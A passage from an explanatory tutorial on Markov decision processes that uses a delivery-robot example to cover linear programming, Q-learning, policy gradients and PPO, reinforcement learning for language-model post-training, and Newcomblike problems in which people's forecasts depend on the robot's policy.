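The number of policies is a very loose upper bound on the number of rounds policy iteration needs. According to RL Theory's *Policy Iteration*, the total work to find an optimal policy grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1 / (1 − γ). The bound for value iteration also grows with the accuracy required. If two actions are almost equally good, value iteration may need many sweeps to tell them apart, while policy iteration compares their exact values.

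### Linear programming over occupancy measures

A third way to solve the problem uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state when it follows that policy. A visit k steps ahead counts as γᵏ of a visit. Abel and colleagues used discounted visits like these to check whether a Markov reward could express a task.

Let x be the discounted number of deliveries from High, y the number of charges and z the number of slow deliveries from Low, with y and z discounted in the same way. From a start in High, the best policy gives x = 6.90, y = 3.10 and z = 0. The total is 10 for any policy, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯ = 10. *Reinforcement Learning* multiplies these counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. Each delivery from High earns 5 and each charge earns nothing, so the expected return is 5 × 6.90, which matches 34.48 up to rounding.

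The possible occupancy measures have to balance. Discounted visits to a state must equal the starting visit, if the run starts there, plus 0.9 times the visits that lead to it. For the battery problem, this means that

x = 1 + 0.45x + 0.9y

y + z = 0.45x + 0.9z.

Every charge leads to High, as do half of the deliveries from High, which account for the 0.45x in the equation for x. The linear program maximises 5x + 2z subject to these two equations, with x, y and z non-negative. *Markov Decision Process (Part I)* states the general version and derives a policy from the solution by dividing the visits for each action by all visits to the state. In Low, the robot charges on a fraction y / (y + z) of its visits, which is all of them here. These fractions are undefined for a state with no visits, so a modeller who wants a policy that is best in every state has to give each state a positive starting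 probability.

The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. A delivery from High contributes 5 per discounted visit, no matter how often the robot makes one or what else it does. If the company tosses a fair coin at the start of the run to choose which of the two deterministic policies to use throughout, the expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns.

| Policy | x | y | z | Expected return |
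|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge in Low | 6.90 | 3.10 | 0 | 34.48 |
| Always deliver | 1.82 | 0 | 8.18 | 25.45 |
| Toss a coin once, then keep to one of them | 4.36 | 1.55 | 4.09 | 29.97 |

Every number for the coin toss, including the return, is the average of the two numbers above it. This does not hold if the robot tosses a new coin each time it reaches Low, a policy that also charges with probability one half but has a return of 32. The return is therefore linear in how much the robot uses each action, but not in the policy's action probabilities.

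The policy that tosses one coin has to remember the result. A memoryless policy that charges with probability 27.5% on each visit to Low has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that such a memoryless match exists for any policy in a finite discounted MDP, however much the policy remembers. RL Theory uses the result to show that memory cannot raise the best return, and notes that the matching policy can depend on where the run starts.

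Linearity gives another reason why a deterministic policy is enough. The possible measures in the battery problem form a line segment with the two deterministic policies at its ends, and a linear function on a segment is largest at an end. In larger problems, the segment becomes a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners, and some corner has the highest return. This argument requires a fixed reward for each action in each state, but if the resident's forecast depended on the policy, the reward for a delivery could change with the visits.

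Linear programming is particularly convenient when the company adds a limit. Suppose the robot shares its charging bay and may use at most 2 discounted charges, so y ≤ 2. The best solution is then x = 5.09, y = 2 and z = 2.91, with a return of 31.27. The robot charges in about 41% of its visits to Low. Always delivering also meets the limit but earns only 25.45, and always charging exceeds it, so the best policy has to be random. The theorem about deterministic policies applies only to problems without such limits.

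An equivalent linear program solves for the values. It minimizes V(High) subject to the constraint that V in each state is at least as large as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every action there. The minimum is again 34.48. The simplex method is a standard way to solve linear programs, and policy iteration is a version of it that can change the action in many states in a single step.

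### Choosing a method

Value iteration is the easiest method to program and needs the least computation per round. A sweep takes at most about S² × A operations, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A round of policy iteration can take about S³ more operations, because it solves a system of equations. For the robot with ten doors, which has 2,048 states, S² is about 4 million and S³ about 9 billion. Both methods take far fewer operations if each action can lead to only a few states.

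Policy iteration usually makes up for some of this by needing fewer rounds. When both methods start from the same values, its estimates after each round are at least as close to the true values as those from value iteration. It is a good choice when γ is close to 1, when the number of states is moderate or when the company wants an exact answer. A compromise, which *MDP algorithms* calls optimistic policy iteration, replaces the exact evaluation with a few quick sweeps for the current policy.

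Linear programming has the best theoretical guarantee, since its running time does not grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ). But Helmert and Röger, in *Planning and Optimization*, warn that linear programs often take too much computation in practice, even for small MDPs. Linear programming makes most sense when the problem has limits on averages, which the other two methods cannot handle directly, or when the modeller wants the occupancy measure itself.

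None of the three methods avoids the growth in the number of states, which doubles with each extra yes-or-no fact. With thirty doors instead of ten, the robot's records and battery levels combine into more than 2 billion states, and including which of 100 corners it is at raises the total to more than 200 billion. Storing one copy of V at eight bytes per value would then take about 1.7 terabytes. A guarantee of polynomial time helps little here, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of facts.

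### Planning without sweeping every state

A robot with a full battery at a particular corner can search forward from that state, choose one action, observe the result and search again, without working out what to do in 200 billion other situations. But searching every possibility soon takes too much computation. With two actions and two possible results for each, there are about a million branches after ten steps, and with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead still counts for 35% of its value.

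Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, deal with this by sampling. Their algorithm, UCT, needs a simulator that can draw a next state and a reward, and it builds a tree of the situations that come up in simulated runs. Each run of a typical version has four steps:

1. Start at the robot's current state and move down the tree, choosing the action with the highest score in each state.
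2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Continue with a simple policy, such as random actions, up to a set depth.
4. Go back up the tree and add the run's discounted return from each point to the average for the action taken there.

The score comes from research on bandits, which are problems in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For an action that the search has tried n times in a situation it has visited N times, the score is

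average return + c × √(ln N / n),

where c is a number that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that charging has averaged 30 over 90 tries and delivering slowly 27 over 10, with c = 10. Charging scores 30 + 2.3 = 32.3 and delivering slowly scores 27 + 6.8 = 33.8, so the next run tries delivering slowly. If it keeps doing badly, its score falls and the search spends most of its remaining runs on charging.

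Most of the tree therefore grows along promising lines, and the search never visits most of the 200 billion states. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that UCT is consistent, meaning its choice converges on the best action as the number of simulated runs grows. In their experiments, UCT was significantly more efficient than the alternatives in several domains. This kind of search later became well known for its success at the board game Go.

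A consistent search can still give poor results if it runs for only a few seconds. It seldom follows a line of play that begins with a poor-looking move, so it can take a long time to discover that the line is valuable. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best tree search for choosing actions online, even though most of the successes up to then had used it. There is good reason to doubt the bandit rule in particular. It limits bad pulls because a gambler loses money on each one, but a bad simulated delivery uses only computing time, and the robot may benefit from running many of them to learn which real action to take.

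## Learning a policy when the model is unknown

Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all need the battery table, and UCT needs at least a simulator. A company that has just bought the robot may have neither, because it doesn't know how often a delivery drains the battery or what a slow delivery earns. The robot then has to learn both by trying, and a bad try loses a real delivery.

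The robot also sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it charges, it doesn't learn what a slow delivery would have earned. A poor return at the end of the day doesn't show which of several hundred decisions caused it. A 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this credit assignment problem the biggest one a learner faces. It divides the solutions into model-free methods, which learn values or a policy directly, and model-based methods, which estimate T and R first.

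### Q-learning

Q-learning, a model-free method from 1989, keeps a table with an estimate of Q∗ for every state and action. After each step the robot knows the state s it was in, its action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate, based on the latest step, and the old one. The new estimate is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, except that it uses the next state that occurred instead of averaging over possible next states, so it doesn't require transition probabilities.

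In the battery problem the table has three entries. Suppose they all start at 0 and α is 0.5.

1. The robot delivers in High, earns 5 and drops to Low. Both entries for Low are still 0, so the fresh estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. Q(High, deliver) moves halfway there, to 2.5.
2. The robot charges in Low, earns nothing and returns to High. The fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so Q(Low, charge) rises to 1.125.

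The value of charging is now positive, even though charging has never produced a reward itself, because it leads to a state where the robot has received one.

The course notes *Q-Learning* give conditions under which the estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the robot must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each pair must also satisfy

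α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + ⋯ = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + ⋯ < ∞.

The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the randomness of individual steps average out. A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.5 breaks the condition on squares. Even if the table already held the true values, each delivery from High would move its entry up or down by about 0.78, depending on whether the battery dropped. Rates of 1/n² add up to only about 1.64, so an estimate can stall before it reaches the true value. The theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes, and it assumes infinitely many tries, which no real robot can make.

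### Choosing what to try

A robot that always takes the action with the highest current estimate can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose the table is all zeros and the robot's first action in Low is a slow delivery. It earns 2, so the entry for slow deliveries rises to 1, while the entry for charging stays at 0. The robot therefore keeps delivering slowly and never leaves Low. Its estimate for slow deliveries rises towards 20, the correct value of delivering slowly forever, but the robot never learns that charging is worth 31.03.

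The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks any action at random. Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, instead makes the probability of each action depend on its estimate:

π(a given s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / τ), summed over all actions b.

The temperature τ is positive. A low τ makes the robot almost greedy, and a high τ makes it choose almost evenly among the actions. Kevin Murphy's 2025 overview, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two rules for a choice between two actions.

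| Estimates | ε-greedy choice, ε = 0.1 | Softmax choice, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 5% and 95% | almost 0% and 100% |
| 4 and 6 | 5% and 95% | 12% and 88% |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 5% and 95% | 45% and 55% |

Softmax choice explores mainly among actions that look nearly as good as the best, but its behaviour depends on the units of reward. If the company counts in pence instead of pounds, every gap between action values grows a hundredfold, and the same τ makes the robot almost greedy. The ε-greedy rule doesn't depend on the units, but when it explores, it tries an obviously terrible action as often as a promising one.

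Under either rule, exploration keeps reducing the robot's reward unless ε or τ shrinks over time. In Low, the true values of the two actions differ by only 1.10, so a robot using softmax choice with τ = 1 would still deliver slowly on a quarter of its visits even after learning those values. Murphy also describes a weakness of ε-greedy choice known as dithering. A robot that makes an occasional random turn and then returns to its usual route will rarely reach an unfamiliar part of town. One fix is to repeat the random action for several steps.

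### SARSA and approximate values

SARSA is named after the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Its update is the same as Q-learning's, except that it replaces the largest Q(s′, a′) with the entry for the action the robot takes next.

For example, the robot is back in High after the two updates above. It delivers, earns 5 and drops to Low, where it explores by delivering slowly. Q-learning uses the best entry for Low, 1.125, and raises Q(High, deliver) from 2.5 to 4.26. SARSA uses the entry for delivering slowly in Low, which is 0, and raises Q(High, deliver) only to 3.75.

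SARSA therefore learns the value of the policy the robot is following, including its experiments. If the robot keeps ε at 0.1 forever, the value of High settles around 34.31 under SARSA, compared with 34.48 under Q-learning. The gap is bigger when experiments are dangerous. If a random turn could put the robot in a canal, SARSA would give the waterside street a lower value because of that risk, while Q-learning would value the street as if the robot never made a random turn.

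Q-learning can learn from actions chosen in any way, such as those recorded in last year's logs or by another robot. Singh et al. describe it as an off-policy method because it can update its estimates using actions other than those the robot carries out. SARSA is on-policy and needs data from the current policy.

Neither table is practical for a town with 200 billion states. The usual substitute is a neural network that estimates values from a description of the state, so that experience at one corner also changes the estimates for similar corners. Approximating values this way can break the convergence guarantee. Murphy describes a well-known example with seven states and two actions in which every reward is 0. The correct value is 0 everywhere and the approximation can represent it exactly, but learning values from a different policy's data makes the parameters grow without bound. Each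 update changes the estimates that serve as targets for later updates, so the errors compound. Learning can diverge in this way when a method combines approximate values, targets built from its own estimates, and off-policy data.

The deep Q-network (DQN) dealt with this well enough in 2015 to outperform people at various Atari video games. It stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random samples of them, which makes the data less repetitive. It also computes its targets with an older, frozen copy of the network, so the targets don't move with every update.

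Another problem is that the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates contain random errors, the largest estimate will usually be above 0. The robot may then head for a state just because many actions it knows little about are available there. Double Q-learning reduces this error by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

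### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(h) × G(h), summed over all possible runs h,

where P(h) is the probability of the run under the policy and G(h) is its return. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest. Since nobody can list all the runs, the robot has to estimate the gradient from the runs it makes. The estimator takes three steps to derive:

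1. For a given run, the return is a fixed number, so ∇J = Σ ∇P(h) × G(h).
2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇P(h) = P(h) × ∇log P(h). The sum is now an average over runs, weighted by how probable they are, which the robot can estimate by sampling.
3. P(h) is a product of transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, so log P(h) is a sum. The transition probabilities don't contain θ and drop out of the gradient.

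The result is

∇J = E[G(h) × Σ ∇log π(a given s)], summed over the steps of the run.

The term ∇log π is the score function, which gives the direction to change θ to make an action more probable. The robot makes the actions in high-return runs more probable, in proportion to the return. This algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It never uses T, but the first and third steps of the derivation are valid only if changing θ does not affect the rewards or the transition probabilities.

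Estimates like this can be very noisy. For example, suppose the decision in Low is a single choice between charging, worth 31, and delivering slowly, worth 30. Let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of charging. The score is 1 − p for charging and −p for delivering slowly. At p = 0.5, the estimate is 31 × 0.5 = 15.5 if the robot charges and 30 × (−0.5) = −15 if it delivers slowly. The average, 0.25, is the correct gradient, but each estimate is about sixty times that size, so the robot needs thousands of samples to distinguish the gradient from noise.

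A baseline is a number that the method subtracts from the return before multiplying by the score. With a baseline of 30.5, the two estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the noise disappears. The average doesn't change because the average score is always zero, here 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5). This works if the baseline is independent of the action the policy chose, as Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, but the baseline can depend on the state.

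The natural baseline is the value of the state, V(s), which the robot has to learn as well. A method that learns both is an actor-critic method, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of V. The critic also lets the actor learn from a single step instead of waiting for the end of the run. It estimates the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), as

r + γ × V(s′) − V(s).

If the critic has learned the values of the policy that charges in Low, a slow delivery there has an advantage of 2 + 0.9 × 31.03 − 31.03 = −1.10, so the actor makes it less probable. The method removes some noise but adds bias, because if the critic is wrong, the advantage is wrong too.

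According to Murphy, policy gradient methods, unlike approximate Q-learning, provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. They also suit continuous actions such as steering angles, because they don't need to find the largest of infinitely many Q values. But a local optimum may be much worse than the best policy.

### Limiting each update with PPO

Real runs take a lot of time and resources, so it would be useful to make several updates from the same batch of data. After the first update, however, the data come from an old policy. The usual correction multiplies each action's advantage A by ρ, the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Without a limit on ρ, the method can change the policy far more than the data support.

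Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple limit. Their method, PPO, maximizes the average over the batch of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A),

where clip(ρ) replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. (Other widths are possible.) The table shows what this does to an action whose old probability was 0.5.

| Advantage | New probability | ρ × A | clip(ρ) × A | Smaller of the two |
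|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −3.2 |

Raising the probability of a good action from 0.6 to 0.8 does not increase the objective, and neither does lowering the probability of a bad action below 0.4. But if a bad action has become more probable, the full penalty applies and pushes its probability back down. The clip removes the incentive for large changes but does not strictly prevent them, since updates for other actions can still change the same network.

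Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO scored 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without any limit, although one task accounts for the negative score. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average reward over the whole of training in 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, performed best at the end of training in 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

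### Learning a model first

In model-based learning, the robot estimates the table and then plans with it. Suppose it has made 40 deliveries from High and dropped to Low after 18 of them. It estimates T(High, deliver, Low) as 18/40 = 0.45 instead of the true 0.5. If the rest of its table is right, value iteration gives High a value of 35.59, which is 1.10 above the true value, but the best action in Low is still to charge.

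This approach usually needs fewer real steps, because the robot can reuse each observation in as many simulated runs as it has time for. A learner often cycles through acting, improving the model and planning, so its latest plan determines which data it collects next. The Dyna method applies the same Q-learning update to both real and simulated steps. MuZero, a program that plays board and video games, runs a tree search like UCT using a model it has learned.

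Small errors in a model build up over long plans. If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being right, a plan of 50 steps has only about a 61% chance of being right throughout. Planning also tends to select actions that look good only because of errors in the model. If a robot's model wrongly includes a shortcut through a wall, the robot will plan to use it. The robot therefore has to test its plans in the real town and correct the model, or plan only a few steps ahead.

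### Methods in current use

Murphy's list of popular methods includes Q-learning, SARSA, REINFORCE, several actor-critic methods, PPO and model-based learning, so none of the main approaches has replaced the others. The choice depends mainly on how hard it is to collect data. Off-policy methods reuse old data, while PPO suits problems in which a simulator can easily produce new data.

Large language models go through post-training after they have learned to predict text. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes policy gradient methods as the most common reinforcement learning methods at this stage. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) identifies PPO as the earliest and most widely adopted of them, and reports that use of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has grown since developers used it for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

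Lower computing requirements explain much of the shift from PPO to GRPO. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), PPO needs four models during training: the policy, a reference copy that keeps it from drifting too far, a reward model and a critic. GRPO drops the critic and instead samples a group of answers to the same question, using their average reward as the baseline. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. According to *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026), GRPO keeps PPO's clip but gives every step of an answer the same advantage.

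### Language models as Markov decision processes

Researchers apply these methods to language models by treating writing an answer as a run of an MDP. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | Append the token to the text |
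| Reward | A score for the finished answer, and 0 before that |
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version and puts the number of possible actions at 32,000 to 128,000. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The process is Markov because the state contains the whole history. Including the whole history is usually impractical for the robot, but it adds little computation here because the model reads the full text anyway.

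In language model post-training, the transitions are known exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that the reward is missing, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. But knowing the transitions doesn't make planning practical. With 32,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so the learner still has to sample answers.

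Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, question whether this MDP is needed. They argue that the problem reduces to a contextual bandit because the state is just the list of past actions and training spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. In this bandit, the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is a single action, and no intermediate decision has its own consequences.

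If they are right, a simpler method should do as well as GRPO. Their method samples answers from the current model, checks them, and then raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones with equal weight. On grade-school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 91.5% with this method, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO. The gap was larger on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 66% with the simple method and 71% with GRPO.

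The results support the claim that assigning credit to individual tokens adds little on short maths problems with small models. They don't show that the method isn't reinforcement learning. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 also raises the probability of the model's own successful answers and lowers that of its failures. A contextual bandit is still an MDP, with runs of one step. *CPGD* (2025) lists treating each token as an action and treating the whole response as one action as standard ways to model the training of language models.

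In practice, it matters whether steps within an answer differ in ways that training should use. *Hista and Numca* (2026) defines the same MDP and aims to better estimate the value of partly written answers, which would be pointless if only whole answers mattered. The argument of Samineni and colleagues is weaker for a model that searches the web or runs programs as it works, because the results it receives are not its own tokens and a good early search can change what is possible later.

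Samineni and colleagues also point out, independently of their main argument, that the original GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalised 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. In their Countdown experiment, wrong answers grew much longer while correct ones grew only slightly. They conclude that longer answers are not in themselves a sign of better reasoning.

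Old data can also quickly become a problem when training language models. The software that generates answers often calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with the same weights. Han and Hu explain that correcting for this over a whole answer means multiplying together one probability ratio per token. If every ratio is 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, so a few answers can outweigh the rest. Correcting each token separately avoids such large products, but it doesn't correct for how often the old policy produced each partly written answer.

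### The assumption of a fixed environment

All these methods assume that their data come from one environment whose T and R do not depend on the robot's policy. The policy can still affect which states the robot visits.

Q-learning relies on this assumption when it averages results for the same state and action from different months, and DQN relies on it when it trains on old steps. A model-based learner relies on it when it pools counts from different months. PPO corrects old data for changes in the probabilities of actions, but not for changes in how customers react to those actions. In the derivation of the policy gradient, the assumption lets the transition probabilities drop out.

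The resident's parcel can break it. If she learns the robot's habits and the state doesn't record her forecast, a morning delivery might be worth 9.4 in months when she expects it and 5.2 in months when she doesn't. The robot takes the same action in what looks like the same state, and an average of the two rewards may describe neither month. (What a learner ends up doing then depends on how her forecast follows the policy.)

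The company can look for several practical signs of trouble:

- The return falls after deployment. A policy does well in a trial and then gets worse over several weeks as people adapt to it, as in Bell and colleagues' example of the careful cars.
- Learning cycles. Data from months of morning deliveries favour afternoons, data from the following months favour mornings, and each retraining undoes the last.
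- The same state and action have different average results in the logs of different policy versions, by more than chance would explain.

All of these can have other causes. A poor simulator also makes returns fall after deployment, but the drop usually appears on the first day, before anyone could adapt. A learning rate that stays too high or an unstable neural network can make learning cycle even when the town hasn't changed. To check for this, the company can stop the learning and run each competing policy unchanged for a few weeks. In a fixed environment, a given action in a given state has the same average reward under every policy.

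Seasons and road works can change the rewards during such a test, so the company should run the old policy in one town and the new one in a similar town over the same weeks. If rewards for the same state and action fall only in the town with the new policy, people are probably reacting to the robot's changed behaviour, but if they fall in both towns, the cause is probably something other than the policy. Splitting the robots in one town between the two policies would be a weaker test, because residents would see both and might form one forecast for the mixture.

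## Checking whether utility depends on forecasts, and what then fails

The company can use logs to detect that people are reacting to the robot's policy, but only after deploying it. A modeller can often find the problem sooner by asking two questions about each forecast of the robot's behaviour.

### Two questions about each forecast

1. Would expected utility change if the forecast were different and the robot did exactly the same things?
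2. If so, does the user settle her forecast beforehand, compute it from what she has observed, or follow the robot's policy?

To answer the first question, the modeller holds all events fixed except those that the forecast causes. The answer is yes for the resident waiting for her parcel and for a driver who pulls out because she expects the robot to stop, but no for the garage that estimates the robot's mileage.

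To answer the second question, suppose the company installs a new program tonight and the user makes her next forecast before the robot moves. If the new program changes her forecast, the forecast depends on the policy itself. If it doesn't, suppose instead that the robot had acted differently today under the old program. If that would change her next forecast, she computes it from observations. If neither change would affect it, the forecast is fixed beforehand.

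| Does utility depend on the forecast? | Forecast rule | Example | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | The garage's mileage estimate | Ordinary MDP |
| Yes | Fixed beforehand | A probability the resident typed into an app last night | Ordinary MDP with the forecast in the state |
| Yes | Computed from what the user has observed | A probability based on last week's deliveries | MDP with the forecast, or the records behind it, in the state (an observer-aware MDP) |
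| Yes | Following the policy | The probability given by a resident who knows the robot's program | Newcomblike decision process |

An observer-aware MDP is an MDP whose reward also depends on the beliefs a modelled observer forms from the system's past behaviour. A Newcomblike decision process has the same parts as an MDP, but its transition probabilities and rewards depend on the whole policy as well as the state and action, so the reward is R(s, a, π) instead of R(s, a). Bell and colleagues introduced Newcomblike decision processes for cases like their careful cars.

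One system can belong in several rows. Bell and colleagues expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike. Most of a driverless car's surroundings, for example, respond to what the car does and not to its policy. They also mention people who want to watch a cat video but don't, because they know their recommendations will then fill up with cats. These viewers react to the recommender's policy, but the length of the video doesn't depend on it. The modeller should therefore ask the two questions about each forecast separately.

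### The gate example

Suppose the robot's shortest route crosses a resident's yard. She worries about her flower beds, so she leaves the gate open with probability q, where q is her forecast that the robot will drive carefully. An open gate saves the robot time worth 10, and driving fast saves time worth 5 whether or not the gate is open. Careful driving is therefore worth 10q and fast driving 10q + 5.

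If she typed q = 0.6 into the app last night, careful driving is worth 6 and fast driving is worth 11. The robot should drive fast, and an ordinary MDP gives the right answer. The same is true for any other fixed q, since fast driving is always worth 5 more.

Now suppose she knows the robot's program, so that q always equals p, the true probability that the robot drives carefully. The robot drives carefully with probability p and fast with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility is

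p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

This is 10 if the robot always drives carefully and 5 if it always drives fast. Careful driving is the best policy, although fast driving is the better action for every forecast she could make.

| | She expects careful driving (q = 1) | She expects fast driving (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives carefully | 10 | 0 |
| The robot drives fast | 15 | 5 |

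With a fixed forecast, the robot chooses between two numbers in the same column, and the one in the lower row is always higher. If the forecast follows the policy, the robot can only get the 10 at the top left or the 5 at the bottom right, because no policy can make her expect careful driving and also have the robot always drive fast.

Bell and colleagues use the same payoffs for a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, just as driving fast always gives the robot 5 more. But a person the predictor expects to take only the opaque box leaves with far more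 money.

Philosophers still disagree about what the person should do once she is standing in front of the boxes. Causal decision theory says to take both, because her choice can't change their contents. Evidential decision theory says to take one, because people who do so usually find the million. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also consider the policy she would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which is to take one box. The company is in this earlier position if it writes the robot's program before the resident makes her forecast. If she based her forecast on last year's program and will never revise it, q is fixed and the company should choose fast driving.

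### Direct and forecast effects

To see why the two comparisons disagree, it helps to keep p and q separate. The robot's expected utility is

U(p, q) = 10q + 5(1 − p).

Raising p slightly has two effects. The direct effect is −5 per unit of p, because the robot gives up fast driving more often. The indirect effect, through the forecast, is 10 times the change in q per unit of p. When q equals p, the indirect effect is +10, so the total effect is +5.

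Bellman's equation includes only the direct effect. It compares actions using a single table of rewards, calculated for one value of q. The forecast effect would appear only if the table changed as the robot compared actions. Bell and colleagues point out that the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem therefore violates the Bellman optimality equation. In the gate example, always driving carefully is worth 10, but at q = 1 the right-hand side of the equation is 15, the larger of 10 and 15. The equation holds for always driving fast, which is worth 5, the larger of 0 and 5. An algorithm that looks for a solution to the equation can therefore find the worse policy and report no error.

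Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, make the same separation for problems with many states. They calculate the value of running one policy in an environment that has adapted to another. The goal is to maximise the value of a policy in the environment that has adapted to it. Value iteration and policy iteration instead hold the environment fixed and vary only the policy the robot runs.

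Careful driving can be better even if the forecast is imperfect. Suppose the resident's forecast changes only half as much as the policy, with q = 0.25 + 0.5p. She then leaves the gate open with probability 0.75 if the robot is always careful and 0.25 if it is always fast. The forecast effect falls to +5, which exactly cancels the direct effect, so both policies are worth 7.5. If her forecast responded more strongly than this, careful driving would be better.

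This break-even point depends on the stakes. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is also right 75% of the time. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000, so the forecast effect is still about 500 times as large as the direct one. Taking one box is the better policy here even if the predictor is right just over 50.05% of the time.

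Bell and colleagues describe an exception in which an ordinary MDP works even though somebody predicts the robot. Suppose the resident predicts the action itself and is right 90% of the time, whichever action it is, and the robot can't randomise in a way she fails to foresee. Careful driving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and fast driving 0.1 × 10 + 5 = 6. Each action has a single expected reward, so the modeller can write both numbers in the table, and solving Bellman's equation correctly gives careful driving. Bell and colleagues prefer the version in which the forecast depends on the policy, because an AI system can usually act at least pseudo-randomly, while somebody with its source code can work out the probability of each action.

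A forecast that depends on the policy also breaks the separation between states that dynamic programming relies on. Suppose the resident reads the program's rules for two streets, A and B, and sets q to the average probability of careful driving on the two. Her gate is on A, and B has no gate. If today's run is a single step on A, a robot that would drive fast on both streets earns 5. A robot that drives fast on A but would drive carefully on B has q = 0.5 and earns 5 + 5 = 10. The extra 5 comes entirely from the rule for B, which the robot doesn't visit.

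If the run is on B instead, careful driving there loses 5 and gains nothing. So no single policy is best from both starting points, as one would be in an ordinary finite MDP. Bell and colleagues note that the best policy can also depend on the starting state in Newcomblike decision processes in general.

### When expected utility is not linear

In the gate example, expected utility is 5 + 5p, which is linear in p. Linear programming would fail here despite this linearity, because it requires a fixed reward for each action. Utilities that are nonlinear in p cause a further problem.

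Suppose the robot can leave a parcel at the front or back door, and each is worth 10. The resident forecasts that it will use the front door with probability q. Her error is 1 − q if it uses the front door and q if it uses the back, and utility falls by 4 times the square of this error. If the robot always uses the same door and she knows which one, her error is 0 and utility is 10. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin and she knows that, q is 0.5 and her error is 0.5 either way. Utility is then 10 − 4 × 0.25 = 9, which is 1 less than if the robot always used the same door.

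For any probability p of using the front door, with q = p, the expected penalty is

p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p² = 4p(1 − p).

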